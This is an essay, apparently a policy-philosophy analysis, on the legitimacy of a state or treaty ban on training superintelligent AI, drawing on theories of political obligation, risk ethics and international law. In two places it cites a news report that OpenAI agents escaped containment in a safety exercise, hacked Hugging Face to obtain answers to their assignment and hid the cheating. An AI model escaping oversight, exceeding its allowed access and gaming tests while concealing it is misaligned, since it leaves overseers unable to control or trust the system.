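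Even if she is wrong, fairness may not be what obliges her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* suggests that Klosko may be relying on a duty to help supply others with essential goods. Klosko himself doesn't think fairness is enough. In *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (2004), he combines it with a natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good.

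### A duty to accept a common rule

John Rawls thought that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". The duty is natural in that nobody has to do anything to acquire it, so on this view Nora has it regardless of what she has signed or gained.

Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano explain why such a duty would require Nora to obey laws she thinks are mistaken. People who are trying to be fair still disagree because they have different backgrounds, favour their own interests without noticing, and make mistakes about facts and morals. If everyone acted on private judgement, the people with the most power would impose theirs on the rest. A shared law settles what everyone will do while the argument continues. Nora's disagreement is therefore no reason to exempt her, since disagreement is why people need a shared law.

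Simmons objects that a duty to support just institutions can't tie Nora to one country. If Danish institutions are more just, or need more help, she could fulfill the duty by supporting those instead. Defenders reply that justice is partly a matter of how we treat the people we live among, and Nora can't treat other Californians fairly by obeying Danish law. This is a good answer while she lives in California, but it causes problems when she moves abroad.

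Christiano adds that the common law must come from a process that publicly treats people as equals, which he thinks only democracy does. Nora could vote against the law, publish her evidence and campaign for repeal. If she ignores the law instead, she gives her opinion more weight than the opinions of all the citizens who supported it.

Estlund points out that tossing a coin is also fair to everyone, so fairness alone can't explain why a vote has authority. Christiano can answer that a vote gives everyone equal influence over the decision, whereas a coin toss gives no one any. He also limits what a majority may do, since a vote to take away some citizens' basic rights would violate the equality that gives voting its authority.

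A limit on the size of training runs probably doesn't violate a basic right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty comes closer to violating one with its rules against teaching and publishing some AI research, because Nora needs to be able to argue that the ban is a mistake. And an official who shut down her company without a statute couldn't claim democratic authority, because no vote would have authorized the shutdown.

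The philosophers Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter ask whether a government may bypass democracy in emergencies such as climate change and pandemics, when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence is strong and the democratic process is failing. Someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone will think AI is such a case. But Nora disputes the strength of the evidence, and a government that could settle that dispute in its own favour could declare an emergency whenever it liked.

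### When officials know better

Joseph Raz held that authority exists to serve the people under it. On his "service conception", a government has authority over Nora if she would follow the reasons that already apply to her better by obeying it than by relying on her own judgement. She already has a reason not to kill people. If the compute threshold makes her less likely to kill people, it can bind her, even though she doesn't believe it helps.

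Raz says that a legitimate authority's order replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh against them. Deferring to better judgement would have little point if the person then reconsidered the whole question.

Raz also thinks a government can have authority over some people and not others. In one of his examples, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Nora could compare herself to the pharmacologist, because she probably knows more about training AI models than anyone in the agency that wants to imprison her.

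But Nora may know how to build a system without knowing what it will do once it is much cleverer than its builders, and she stands to make a fortune if the answer is reassuring. Officials might also help her act on her own reasons even if they know no more than she does. If several companies have good reason to stop but none can safely stop alone, a common limit solves their problem, and the exact limit matters less than whether they all keep to it.

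Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz ignores citizens' role in governing themselves, so on Raz's theory a wise dictator could apparently have as much authority as a parliament. Raz replied to a related objection that it shows only that knowing better isn't enough for political authority, and that knowing better could still be necessary. He also thought that in some matters it is more important to decide for ourselves than to decide correctly. This explains why a wise official has no right to choose Nora's husband, but it gives her little support for deciding for herself about a training run that might kill strangers.

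### Reasons a dissenter could accept

Another group of philosophers thinks that coercion is legitimate only if the state can justify it to the people it coerces. Rawls applied this test mainly to the constitution. He held that political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could accept. The AI law can therefore be legitimate even if Nora thinks it is foolish, as long as she could accept the system that produced it. The law's supporters should still give reasons that don't depend on a particular religion or philosophy of life. "AI might kill your children" is such a reason, even if Nora thinks it is false.

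Gerald Gaus set a harder test. Reasonable people may accept a rule for different reasons, but each of them must have enough reason to prefer it to having no rule. Nora would rather have no compute limit at all. If her view is reasonable, the limit fails the test. Gaus could ask whether she would still hold that view after thinking carefully about the evidence, but informed people who have done so still disagree about superintelligence.

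Gaus's test gives a single dissenter something close to a veto. The usual response is to define "reasonable" more narrowly, which makes agreement easier by excluding people who disagree. The test also treats having no law as the default, but people who fear superintelligence could object that nobody has justified the danger to them either.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find similar problems in proposals to let the public choose the values of AI systems. Any vote or discussion needs rules, such as equal votes, that some people affected might reasonably reject. If everyone has to agree, the result may be too weak to regulate anything.

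### Huemer's vigilante

Michael Huemer denies that states have any special authority. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a man who catches vandals in his neighbourhood and locks them in his basement. The man then charges his neighbours for this service and threatens to lock them up too if they refuse to pay. Nearly everyone would call him a criminal. Huemer argues that governments do the same thing, and that none of the usual theories explains why they may do it.

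One could object that the vigilante has no legislature, published rules or courts, so Huemer adds them to the story. If the man writes a code and holds fair trials in his garage, he still seems to have no right to his neighbours' money. A better objection is that several vigilantes with different codes would soon be fighting each other, so people need one common set of rules. Huemer thinks private agencies and arbitrators could keep the peace, but no large modern society has tried this arrangement.

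Huemer does allow coercion in emergencies. If a lifeboat will sink unless the passengers bail out water, and the others refuse, one passenger may force them to. But this doesn't entitle him to give orders about other things. On this view, a government could stop Nora if a private person would be justified in using the same force to prevent the same danger. If the danger is imaginary, locking her up is kidnapping, even if a large majority voted for the law.

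So if Nora stays in California, Rawls, Waldron and Christiano can justify enforcing the law without first proving her wrong, as long as the law is a good-faith attempt to protect people and respects basic rights. Raz, Simmons and Huemer would also need to know whether she or the lawmakers had judged the danger better. Klosko's argument from fairness works only if the ban actually protects her, and Gaus's test probably rules the law out.

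### The same developer abroad

Now suppose Nora is Brazilian and works in São Paulo. Brazil's elected government has refused to join an AI treaty, and training large models is legal there. The United States and China lead the treaty and threaten to destroy her data centre if she goes ahead. She has no vote in either country.

Neither Nora nor her government has consented to anything. Locke considered a similar problem when he asked how a state could punish a foreigner whom its legislature had no authority to command. He answered that everyone has a natural right to punish people who endanger mankind, and that a state uses this right when it punishes foreigners. This would allow the treaty powers to act against Nora, but only if she really does endanger mankind.

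Fair play is a weak basis for the treaty's authority over Nora. If the treaty prevents extinction, she benefits from it, but she can't refuse the benefit. Klosko also requires a fair division of benefits and burdens, which is hard to find in a treaty that gives two governments a veto over everyone else and denies chips to countries outside it. Ronald Dworkin's theory, which derives the duty to obey from membership of a political community, doesn't apply to her.

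The natural duty to support just institutions may extend across borders. Kant thought that people who can't avoid living side by side must accept a common legal order. If a model trained in São Paulo could kill people in Chicago, Brazilians and Americans live side by side in the relevant sense, and Brazil may have a duty to negotiate a common rule. But the United States and China have no right to write that rule by themselves, since they would be imposing their private judgement on Brazil, just as Nora would have imposed hers on her fellow Californians.

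Simmons's objection applies here too. If living under a just and democratic legal order were enough to create a duty to obey, one democracy could annex another by force, give its citizens the vote, and immediately acquire authority over them. Most people would think the conquered country had lost something it had a right to.

Christiano's argument from equal votes gives the treaty powers no authority over Nora. Arash Abizadeh has argued that a democracy owes foreigners a say in its border policy because its borders coerce them. David Miller replied that keeping someone out isn't coercion, because it prevents one course of action and leaves others open. On Miller's view, refusing to sell Nora chips would need much less justification than bombing the data centre where she uses them. Still, the people of Chicago have no vote in Brazil, and they can complain that Brazilians are deciding how much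 danger Chicago must live with.

Raz's theory could give the treaty powers authority over Nora, because it doesn't make authority depend on votes or citizenship. They would have it if they were effective in practice and she would follow her own reasons better by obeying them. This seems too generous to foreign governments. A well-run country could claim authority over food safety in a badly run one, though most people would think the second country was entitled to make its own mistakes. That entitlement is less clear when the mistakes kill people elsewhere.

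Rawls wrote his principle of legitimacy for citizens who share a constitution, and based international rules on agreement between well-ordered peoples. Gaus's test would presumably let Nora object just as she could at home. Allen Buchanan is more willing to do without Brazil's agreement. He argues that states often consent to bad rules and that international law already binds some states without their consent. He and Robert Keohane proposed that a global institution is legitimate if it avoids serious injustice, works better than any obvious alternative, and follows its own procedures. A treaty body could meet those standards, but probably not if it bombed São Paulo before trying to negotiate.

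On Huemer's view, Congress has no more authority over a Californian than over a Brazilian, so a danger that would justify force against one would justify it against the other, if force were equally necessary and did no more harm to bystanders.

Under most of the theories, therefore, the treaty powers have no right to Nora's obedience. Only the danger itself could justify stopping her. Congress can tell a Californian that the country has debated the question and settled it for now, but the US and Chinese governments can't say that to a Brazilian, so they need much better evidence that she is wrong.

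### Predictable force

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted to explain how he could support a ban backed by force while opposing attacks like this one. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he said that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein taught him to admit that politics rests on force.

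He answers that a tax office differs from a bandit because people can learn the law's rules and stay out of trouble. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the law, and to be able to avoid trouble with it by not building a superintelligence.

Legal philosophers have worked out what makes force predictable. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, a king who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides cases without general rules, keeps his rules secret, and applies new ones to things people have already done. He writes rules that nobody can understand, that contradict each other, or that nobody can obey, and he keeps changing them. When he finally produces a decent code, he ignores it in his own judgements. Fuller thought a government that behaved like this gave its subjects no reason to feel bound by its laws.

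A compute threshold does well by these standards, since Nora can obey it just by training a smaller model. The Sanders and Casar bill's ban on precursor traits does worse, as it did on Yudkowsky's test, because such a trait may show up only after training.

Raz agreed that people must be able to plan their lives around the law, and added that this requires independent courts and limits on police discretion. But in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977), he compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for both good and bad purposes. He argued that a state that practised slavery could in principle follow the rule of law better than a democracy does. Fuller hoped that wicked rulers would find his principles hard to keep, but Raz seems closer to the truth. South Africa published its apartheid pass laws and enforced them for decades, so black workers could usually find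 out where they were forbidden to live.

Yudkowsky concedes that predictable and avoidable violence can "still be terribly unjust", and one of his examples is a law against building houses that makes rents enormous. Christmas's *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity* quotes a passage by Elizabeth Anscombe that goes further. She imagined living in a place "rather smoothly run by the Mafia" and feeling as safe as people do under many governments.

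### Why he thinks private violence would fail

Yudkowsky also argues that private violence wouldn't prevent extinction. Stopping one coal-fired power station prevents some warming, but he thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, not save 5% of humanity. He compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer. Killing puppies wouldn't cure the child, however certain the parent was about the diagnosis.

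Some readers thought this went too far. One commented that shutting down the leading laboratory might give governments months to agree on a treaty. Others answered that violence would make a treaty harder to reach. That seems right, since a treaty needs the support of politicians and voters, and the violence would horrify them. Yudkowsky also says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but that evidence is weaker than he suggests. He needs only the more modest claim that attacks would do a ban more harm than good.

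Another commenter worried that the argument makes terrorism wrong only because it doesn't work. According to the commenter, when people raised this with Yudkowsky on Twitter, he denied it and linked to an older essay arguing that the ends don't justify the means among humans.

Waldron and Christiano could answer him more directly. Someone who attacks an AI company because he is certain of the danger puts his own judgement in place of a decision that belongs to everyone, as Nora does when she breaks the law because she is certain there is no danger. Huemer can't say this, because he doesn't think a public decision has any special authority. He would have to object that the attack kills or injures people without removing the danger, so Yudkowsky's argument matters more to his theory than to the others.

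### When the state is lawless

In the most serious reply, a commenter accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice, but denies that states provide predictable punishment and private people provide vigilante justice. He points out that governments often act capriciously, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge. He also argues that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state.

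He is right that a uniform doesn't make force lawful. But people in 1642 disagreed about what the norms were. Citing an emergency, Parliament claimed control of the militia through an ordinance that Charles had rejected. In The Spectator, a chaplain who openly sides with the king denies that Charles stretched the constitution by rarely summoning Parliament. According to Sanderson (1977), Charles's opponents justified their resistance with a theory that authority rises from the people to their rulers. They were therefore disputing who had the right to rule, which went well beyond complaining that the king had broken the old rules.

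Parliament later broke some of those rules itself. In December 1648 the army kept many members out of the House of Commons, and the remaining members set up a court to try the king even though the House of Lords had refused to agree. If Parliament's force was legitimate because Parliament kept to the norms, it had lost much of that legitimacy by the time Parliament executed him.

The war also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. In the summer of 1642, both the king and Parliament ordered Englishmen to raise troops, and they could not obey one without defying the other. Even if Parliament had the better case, people could no longer easily predict or avoid force. Parliament was also a long-established body that could levy taxes and administer much of the country. Its example might justify a rival government in resisting a lawless king, but it gives little support to a private person who attacks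 a company in a country with elections and working courts.

A Russian commenter describes a different kind of lawlessness. He says Russia's laws on fraud and extremism are so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets the government punish anyone it likes and call it the rule of law. Even people who try to follow the rules are at risk, though they can reduce it by not attracting attention. This is a problem for the treaty Yudkowsky wants, because each government would enforce it through its own police and courts, but it doesn't refute his claim, which he limited to a "high-functioning ideal state". Where laws are used as the commenter describes, a vague ban on AI research would give prosecutors another charge to use against people the government dislikes. A limit on computing power would be harder to misuse, at least if foreign inspectors could check how much was being used.

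## When a dangerous activity may be banned before it does harm

Even if Congress has authority over Nora, the engineer who wants to train a model ten times over the legal limit, there is still the question of what it may forbid. Her training run hasn't hurt anyone and perhaps never will. Criminal law mostly deals with people who have done harm or tried to, but states also ban some activities because they are dangerous. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone, and governments don't let people keep plutonium at home.

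### Mill and the sale of poisons

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a state may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others. Under this harm principle, a state may not ban chatbots for making their users lazy, since that harm falls on the users themselves, but it may ban a machine that is certain to kill its owner's neighbours. Mill also accepted coercion where there was "a definite risk of damage", but he didn't say how large the risk or how strong the evidence had to be, and Nora and her critics disagree about both.

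Mill came closest to her case when he discussed poisons. He thought the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But they also buy it for innocent purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too. He preferred to make the seller label the bottle and record the buyer's name and stated purpose. He also warned that a government can abuse its power to prevent crimes much more easily than its power to punish them, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

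This suggests that governments should register chips and training runs before they ban anything. However, a poison register works because a poisoner kills only a few people and the police can then look up who bought the poison, whereas a register of chips and training runs would be no use after AI had caused human extinction.

Mill also thought past conduct could justify tighter rules. Getting drunk was normally a man's own business, but a man convicted of violence while drunk could fairly be punished just for getting drunk again. Some AI companies have a similar record. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, got onto the internet on their own, and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. On Mill's reasoning, OpenAI could face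 stricter limits than a company whose systems have never escaped containment.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely harm must be before others may forbid an action. Forbidding every action that might injure someone would rule out driving, while never forbidding an action because of its risk would let a man play Russian roulette on strangers as long as the gun didn't go off. Nozick found no natural threshold between these extremes.

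A state could let people take risks and make them pay for any damage they cause. Nozick objected that some people couldn't pay, and that a dangerous activity frightens everyone, including people who are never hurt and so would receive no compensation. Both objections apply to superintelligence. An AI company couldn't pay for human extinction, and no one would be alive to receive the money.

Nozick held that people may prohibit some risky acts in advance, but only if they compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. He imagined forbidding a man with epilepsy to drive. The man might never have had an accident, and he needs to get to work, so the people whom the ban protects should cover the extra cost of his taxis. They would owe nothing to a man forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, because that ban does not disadvantage him in ordinary life.

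An AI company would presumably ask for the trillions it had hoped to earn. Under Nozick's rule it would get much less, because disadvantage is measured against what people can normally do, and people can't normally build a superintelligence. Engineers who lost their profession would have a better claim. Nozick also wouldn't compensate someone who started a project only to be paid to stop, so a firm that rushed to build a data centre after hearing that compensation was planned wouldn't qualify.

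Compensation makes the supporters of a ban bear some of its cost, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate the danger. The case for compensation also suggests that the treaty powers in the Brazilian example should offer to pay Brazil before they threaten to bomb Nora's data centre.

### Precaution on both sides

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a version of environmental law's precautionary principle under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version is modest, since it rejects only one excuse for delay. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something new to prove that it is safe.

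The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including precautions, because all of them carry risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain to be safe protects patients from side effects but exposes them to the disease. A ban on superintelligence can't be proved safe either, since it might delay cures, give officials powers that a later government could abuse, or lead to war with a nuclear-armed state that refuses to comply.

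Sunstein thought it could make sense for governments to guard against a terrible worst outcome when nobody can estimate its probability, after considering what the precaution costs and what dangers it creates. This reasoning could justify a ban on superintelligence, but the ban's supporters have to compare the dangers of superintelligence with the dangers of the ban.

### What a court would ask

Courts in many countries make this comparison with a proportionality test. A law that restricts a right must have an important aim and help to achieve it. The law must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work about as well, and the harm it does must not be out of proportion to the good.

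Canada's Supreme Court set out an influential test for when a law may limit rights in 1986, in the case of David Oakes, whom the police had caught with eight small vials of hashish oil. A statute presumed that anyone who possessed drugs meant to sell them unless he proved otherwise. The court agreed that suppressing the drug trade was an important aim, but it struck down the presumption because having a little hashish oil doesn't show that someone plans to sell it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits means to create superintelligence. A court that followed *Oakes* would probably reject that presumption too, at least for a company that had gone only slightly over the limits.

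A national ban might also fail the test because it wouldn't stop development abroad. If a Chinese company would build the same system six months later, an American ban would restrict Americans without preventing much harm.

Even people who want AI regulation disagree about whether a ban is necessary. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. His *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus 2026) says that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for a number of years, but that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Congress can repeal a permanent ban whenever it likes. But opponents would have to find the votes for repeal, whereas supporters of a temporary pause would have to win again when it expires, perhaps just as the companies are closest to success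 and lobbying hardest.

### A worked example

A simple formula can help with the question of proportion. A ban does more good than harm if

p × r × D > C + a × H

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without the ban, r is the share of that chance the ban removes, and D is the size of the catastrophe. On the other side, C is the loss the ban causes when everything goes as planned, a is the chance that someone abuses the enforcement powers, and H is the harm of that abuse.

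Suppose a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive has a 1% chance of happening, and a ban would cut that chance by a tenth. The ban would then save an expected 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives. Suppose the ban would also delay medicines that would have saved 2 million people, and would carry a 2% chance of a tyranny that kills 100 million. The expected loss would be 2 million lives from the delay plus 2 million from the tyranny. On these numbers the ban saves a net 4 million lives, but changing just one of them can easily reverse the result.

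| Change | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Does the ban do more good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 million | 4 million | Yes |
| p falls from 1% to 0.01% | 80,000 | 4 million | No |
| r falls from 10% to 1% | 800,000 | 4 million | No |
| C rises from 2 million to 10 million | 8 million | 12 million | No |
| a rises from 2% to 10% | 8 million | 12 million | No |
| H rises from 100 million to 1 billion | 8 million | 22 million | No |
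| D rises to 100 trillion | 100 billion | 4 million | Yes |

With the other numbers unchanged, the ban breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. Informed people's estimates lie far above and below that. In a debate about banning superintelligence, Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, put the chance at 0.01%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the Sanders and Casar bill, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If that means a chance of at least 50%, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 5,000. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy at all. That is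 a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but not to treat the chance as zero, because a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate.

The last row of the table counts future people. The figure of 100 trillion comes from Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), which assumes a constant population of 8 billion, with each person living 80 years, for the next million years. Then even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives, and almost any ban seems worthwhile. But a tyranny with perfect surveillance might last a long time too, so future generations should be counted on both sides of the formula. If the tyranny ruined the lives of the same 100 trillion people, H would also be enormous. With a 2% chance of tyranny and a 0.1% reduction in the chance of extinction, the ban would do more good than harm only if living under the tyranny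 were less than a twentieth as bad as never living at all.

The inputs also affect each other. Stricter inspections make it harder to cheat, which raises r, but they also give officials more power to abuse, which raises a. And r could be negative if a ban stopped careful companies while careless ones continued.

A ban that satisfies the formula can still fail the test of necessity if a less restrictive measure would save more lives overall. Suppose registering chips and inspecting them regularly would remove 8% of the danger instead of 10%, cause 500,000 deaths through delays, and carry only a 0.5% chance of the same tyranny. It would save 6.4 million lives and lose 1 million, for a net gain of 5.4 million, compared with 4 million for the ban.

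Even the option with the best total might be wrong. Suppose the government could raise r from 10% to 11% by holding AI researchers' children hostage. By the formula, this would save another 800,000 lives in expectation, far more than the number of children. Hardly anyone would think it permissible. Taking hostages would probably have terrible long-term effects that the calculation doesn't include, and a defender of the formula could point to them, but they don't seem to be the main reason not to do it.

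The total also doesn't show whom the ban would harm. A woman dying of cancer gains little from a lower chance of extinction in twenty years, and the ban may delay the only drug that could save her.

Rights can also count in favour of a ban. If Nora pointed a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a stranger, the police could stop her even if she planned to spend any money she made from it on cancer research. If her training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, she is doing much the same to 8 billion people who haven't agreed to it. This argument doesn't need to show that a ban would do more good than harm, but it still needs an estimate of the risk, because driving past a school also imposes a tiny chance of death on the children, and that isn't enough to justify banning it.

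### When one person could destroy everything

The formula counts tyranny as a harm, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) whether civilisation might need some of the powers that a tyrant would want. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

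Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium that only states can easily make. Suppose physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have tried to ban glass, metal and batteries, but somebody would have blown up a city anyway. He hypothesizes that further technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and at global governance.

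Bostrom's most extreme solution is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones whose recordings a computer checks for suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He doesn't recommend the tags, and he discusses how a government could misuse them.

Huemer reaches a similar conclusion, although he denies that states have any special authority. He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost any of it to do harm, so eventually one person will be able to destroy everything. If one person in a hundred million wanted to, there would be 80 such people worldwide.

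Huemer doubts that governments could solve this by restricting a few dangerous technologies, because they may not know in advance which ones are dangerous. He also has little faith in defences, since destroying things usually takes fewer resources than protecting them. He is left with close monitoring of everyone, especially government officials, and ends by asking readers for a better idea.

One reader answered that the state has historically been the best tool for destroying whole peoples, so it is itself an existential risk. Huemer replied that this was "certainly true" but didn't help with dangerous individuals, and that people need a solution to all the existential risks. The reader pointed out that there may be no such solution, and that a strong state could be worse than nothing. The reader seems to be right. Huemer shows that freedom may become very dangerous, but to justify the monitoring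 he would also have to show that monitoring is less dangerous, and he doesn't try to.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a more detailed case against world government in 2008. He observed that totalitarian regimes tended to soften when leaders died or when people could see that foreigners lived better, but under a world government there would be no foreigners for people to compare themselves with. He put the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government within a thousand years at 5%.

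Another of Huemer's readers suggested making the producers and sellers of dangerous technology liable for what their customers do, so that they would screen their customers carefully. This could work for damage that a company can pay for, but if a billion dollars in damages would bankrupt a company, liability gives it no more reason to prevent a trillion dollars of damage than a billion.

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence doesn't yet require anything like freedom tags. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, so inspectors can watch a limited number of large buildings and leave everyone else alone, though that could change.

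### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He lists fifteen developments that could stop them. He classes four as reversible, such as lobbying by AI companies; six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to owners whom nobody tracks; and five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model.

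A company needs thousands of chips to train a model, but it can run the finished one on a few. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A government could order a company to delete a dangerous model, but nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copies remain. Algorithms may also be improving much faster than the threefold yearly gain that the draft treaty assumes. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in about fourteen months, compared with four years at the threefold rate. If a single consumer chip were eventually enough for training, monitoring data centres would no longer work, and governments would have to either stop enforcing the limits or monitor everyone.

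A government that acts while AI training still requires a huge building may never need to look inside anyone's home. This is probably the best reply to people who oppose an early ban because they fear a surveillance state.

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act before the evidence is clear. He proposes that they track chips, fit new ones with devices that report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it. Companies would have to report what their models can do, and the United States and China would exchange information about their data centres. He does not recommend an immediate halt.

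One argument for waiting is that in ten years governments may know which systems are dangerous and could ban only those. Ball also trusts the companies to some extent. He said on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* that he didn't think any leading lab would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the US government. That may be true, but the danger Barnett describes begins when a company trains the model, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without anyone having decided to release them.

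A better argument for waiting is that bans are hard to reverse too, because officials may keep the powers they used to enforce a pause even after companies start training again. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

Neither side can rely on irreversibility alone. If nobody can tell where the point of no return is, no evidence could show Barnett that it was safe to wait, and his opponents could deny that the time for a ban had come, however worrying the evidence. Governments could partly solve this by announcing in advance what would trigger a ban, such as a model that can do an AI researcher's job without help. In the meantime, Barnett's argument strongly supports a chip register, which costs little and which a government could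 abolish later, but it supports prison sentences much less well.

### The complaint that the bill covers today's AI

The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further than a register, and its ban on precursor traits has drawn the most criticism. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the ban would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate AI research and get around restrictions in order to hack into computers, and the bill lists both as precursor traits.

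The bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A court would have to decide whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. Other listed traits include a system's capacity to deceive humans or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, the deception trait would cover a program that bluffs at poker.

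This objection combines two, that the law is too drastic and that it is too vague. A clear ban on today's leading models would be drastic, but developers would know what it meant, and Congress has banned existing products before. If the law is vague, developers can't obey it because they can't understand it, and prosecutors can apply it to whomever they like.

In 1972, the US Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy law in Jacksonville, Florida. The law covered "rogues and vagabonds" and people who strolled around without a lawful purpose. The police had used it to arrest two white women and two black men who were driving to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto". Although the city council had passed the law, its wording was so vague that police officers decided what it prohibited.

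A vague AI law would weaken the argument that Nora must obey Congress because everyone had an equal say in its decision. If Congress hasn't decided whether her model is legal, the prosecutor decides without a vote. The bill requires at least recklessness, which should protect a developer who had no idea that her system had a forbidden trait. But the head of a leading company would struggle to claim ignorance after the bill's sponsors publicly said that today's models have two of the traits.

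Casar defended the bill in September, before Reason's article. Roll Call reports that he said the bill would not pause all AI, spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, and highlighted the precursor ban. He also said that no other industry works by letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he described the target as AI so powerful that humans can't control it or turn it off. That description is narrower than the bill's text, which a court would normally apply.

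The sponsors could reasonably say that the precursor ban has to be broad, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. That justifies banning systems before they are dangerous in themselves, but not leaving developers to guess which systems are banned.

Casar has also said that the bill is "directly modeled" on the laws against developing nuclear weapons, according to Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*. Those laws control plutonium and enriched uranium that might never go into a weapon. But they name the materials, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a piece of uranium is. To follow that model more closely, Congress could have the new department publish a test for each trait and tell developers in advance whether a planned system would pass. Casar's narrower bill against recursive self-improvement would need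 something similar, because the current bill uses that term once and never defines it. Without a definition, an engineer who lets a model write half the code for its successor might not know whether she is committing a crime.

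## What international law allows, and how it is enforced without violence

The United States can send Nora to prison if she breaks the compute limit in California, but it has no police in São Paulo. If the United States and China want to stop a training run there, international law restricts firing missiles much more than refusing to sell chips.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which almost every country has accepted, requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states. If another state bombed a data centre in São Paulo, it would be using force against Brazil, even if a private company owned the building and nobody was inside.

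The UN Charter's ban on threats is a problem for Yudkowsky, who wants the great powers to warn a government plainly before they destroy its data centre. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. If the strike would be unlawful, the warning would therefore break the Charter too.

Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists three exceptions to the ban on force: consent from the state where the target is, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. Consent is the simplest. If Nora defied a Brazilian law and Brazil's government asked for help, American forces could lawfully help shut her down.

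The Security Council needs nine votes from its fifteen members to act, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a decision. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order sanctions in response to any "threat to the peace", or authorise force if it thinks sanctions would be inadequate. The phrase covers much more than an armed attack, and the Council decides what counts.

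The Council can also bind countries that never signed an AI treaty, because UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it ordered every state to outlaw the private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it could issue a similar order on superintelligence. An ordinary treaty can't do this, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it creates no obligations for a state that hasn't agreed to them.

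### How soon is imminent?

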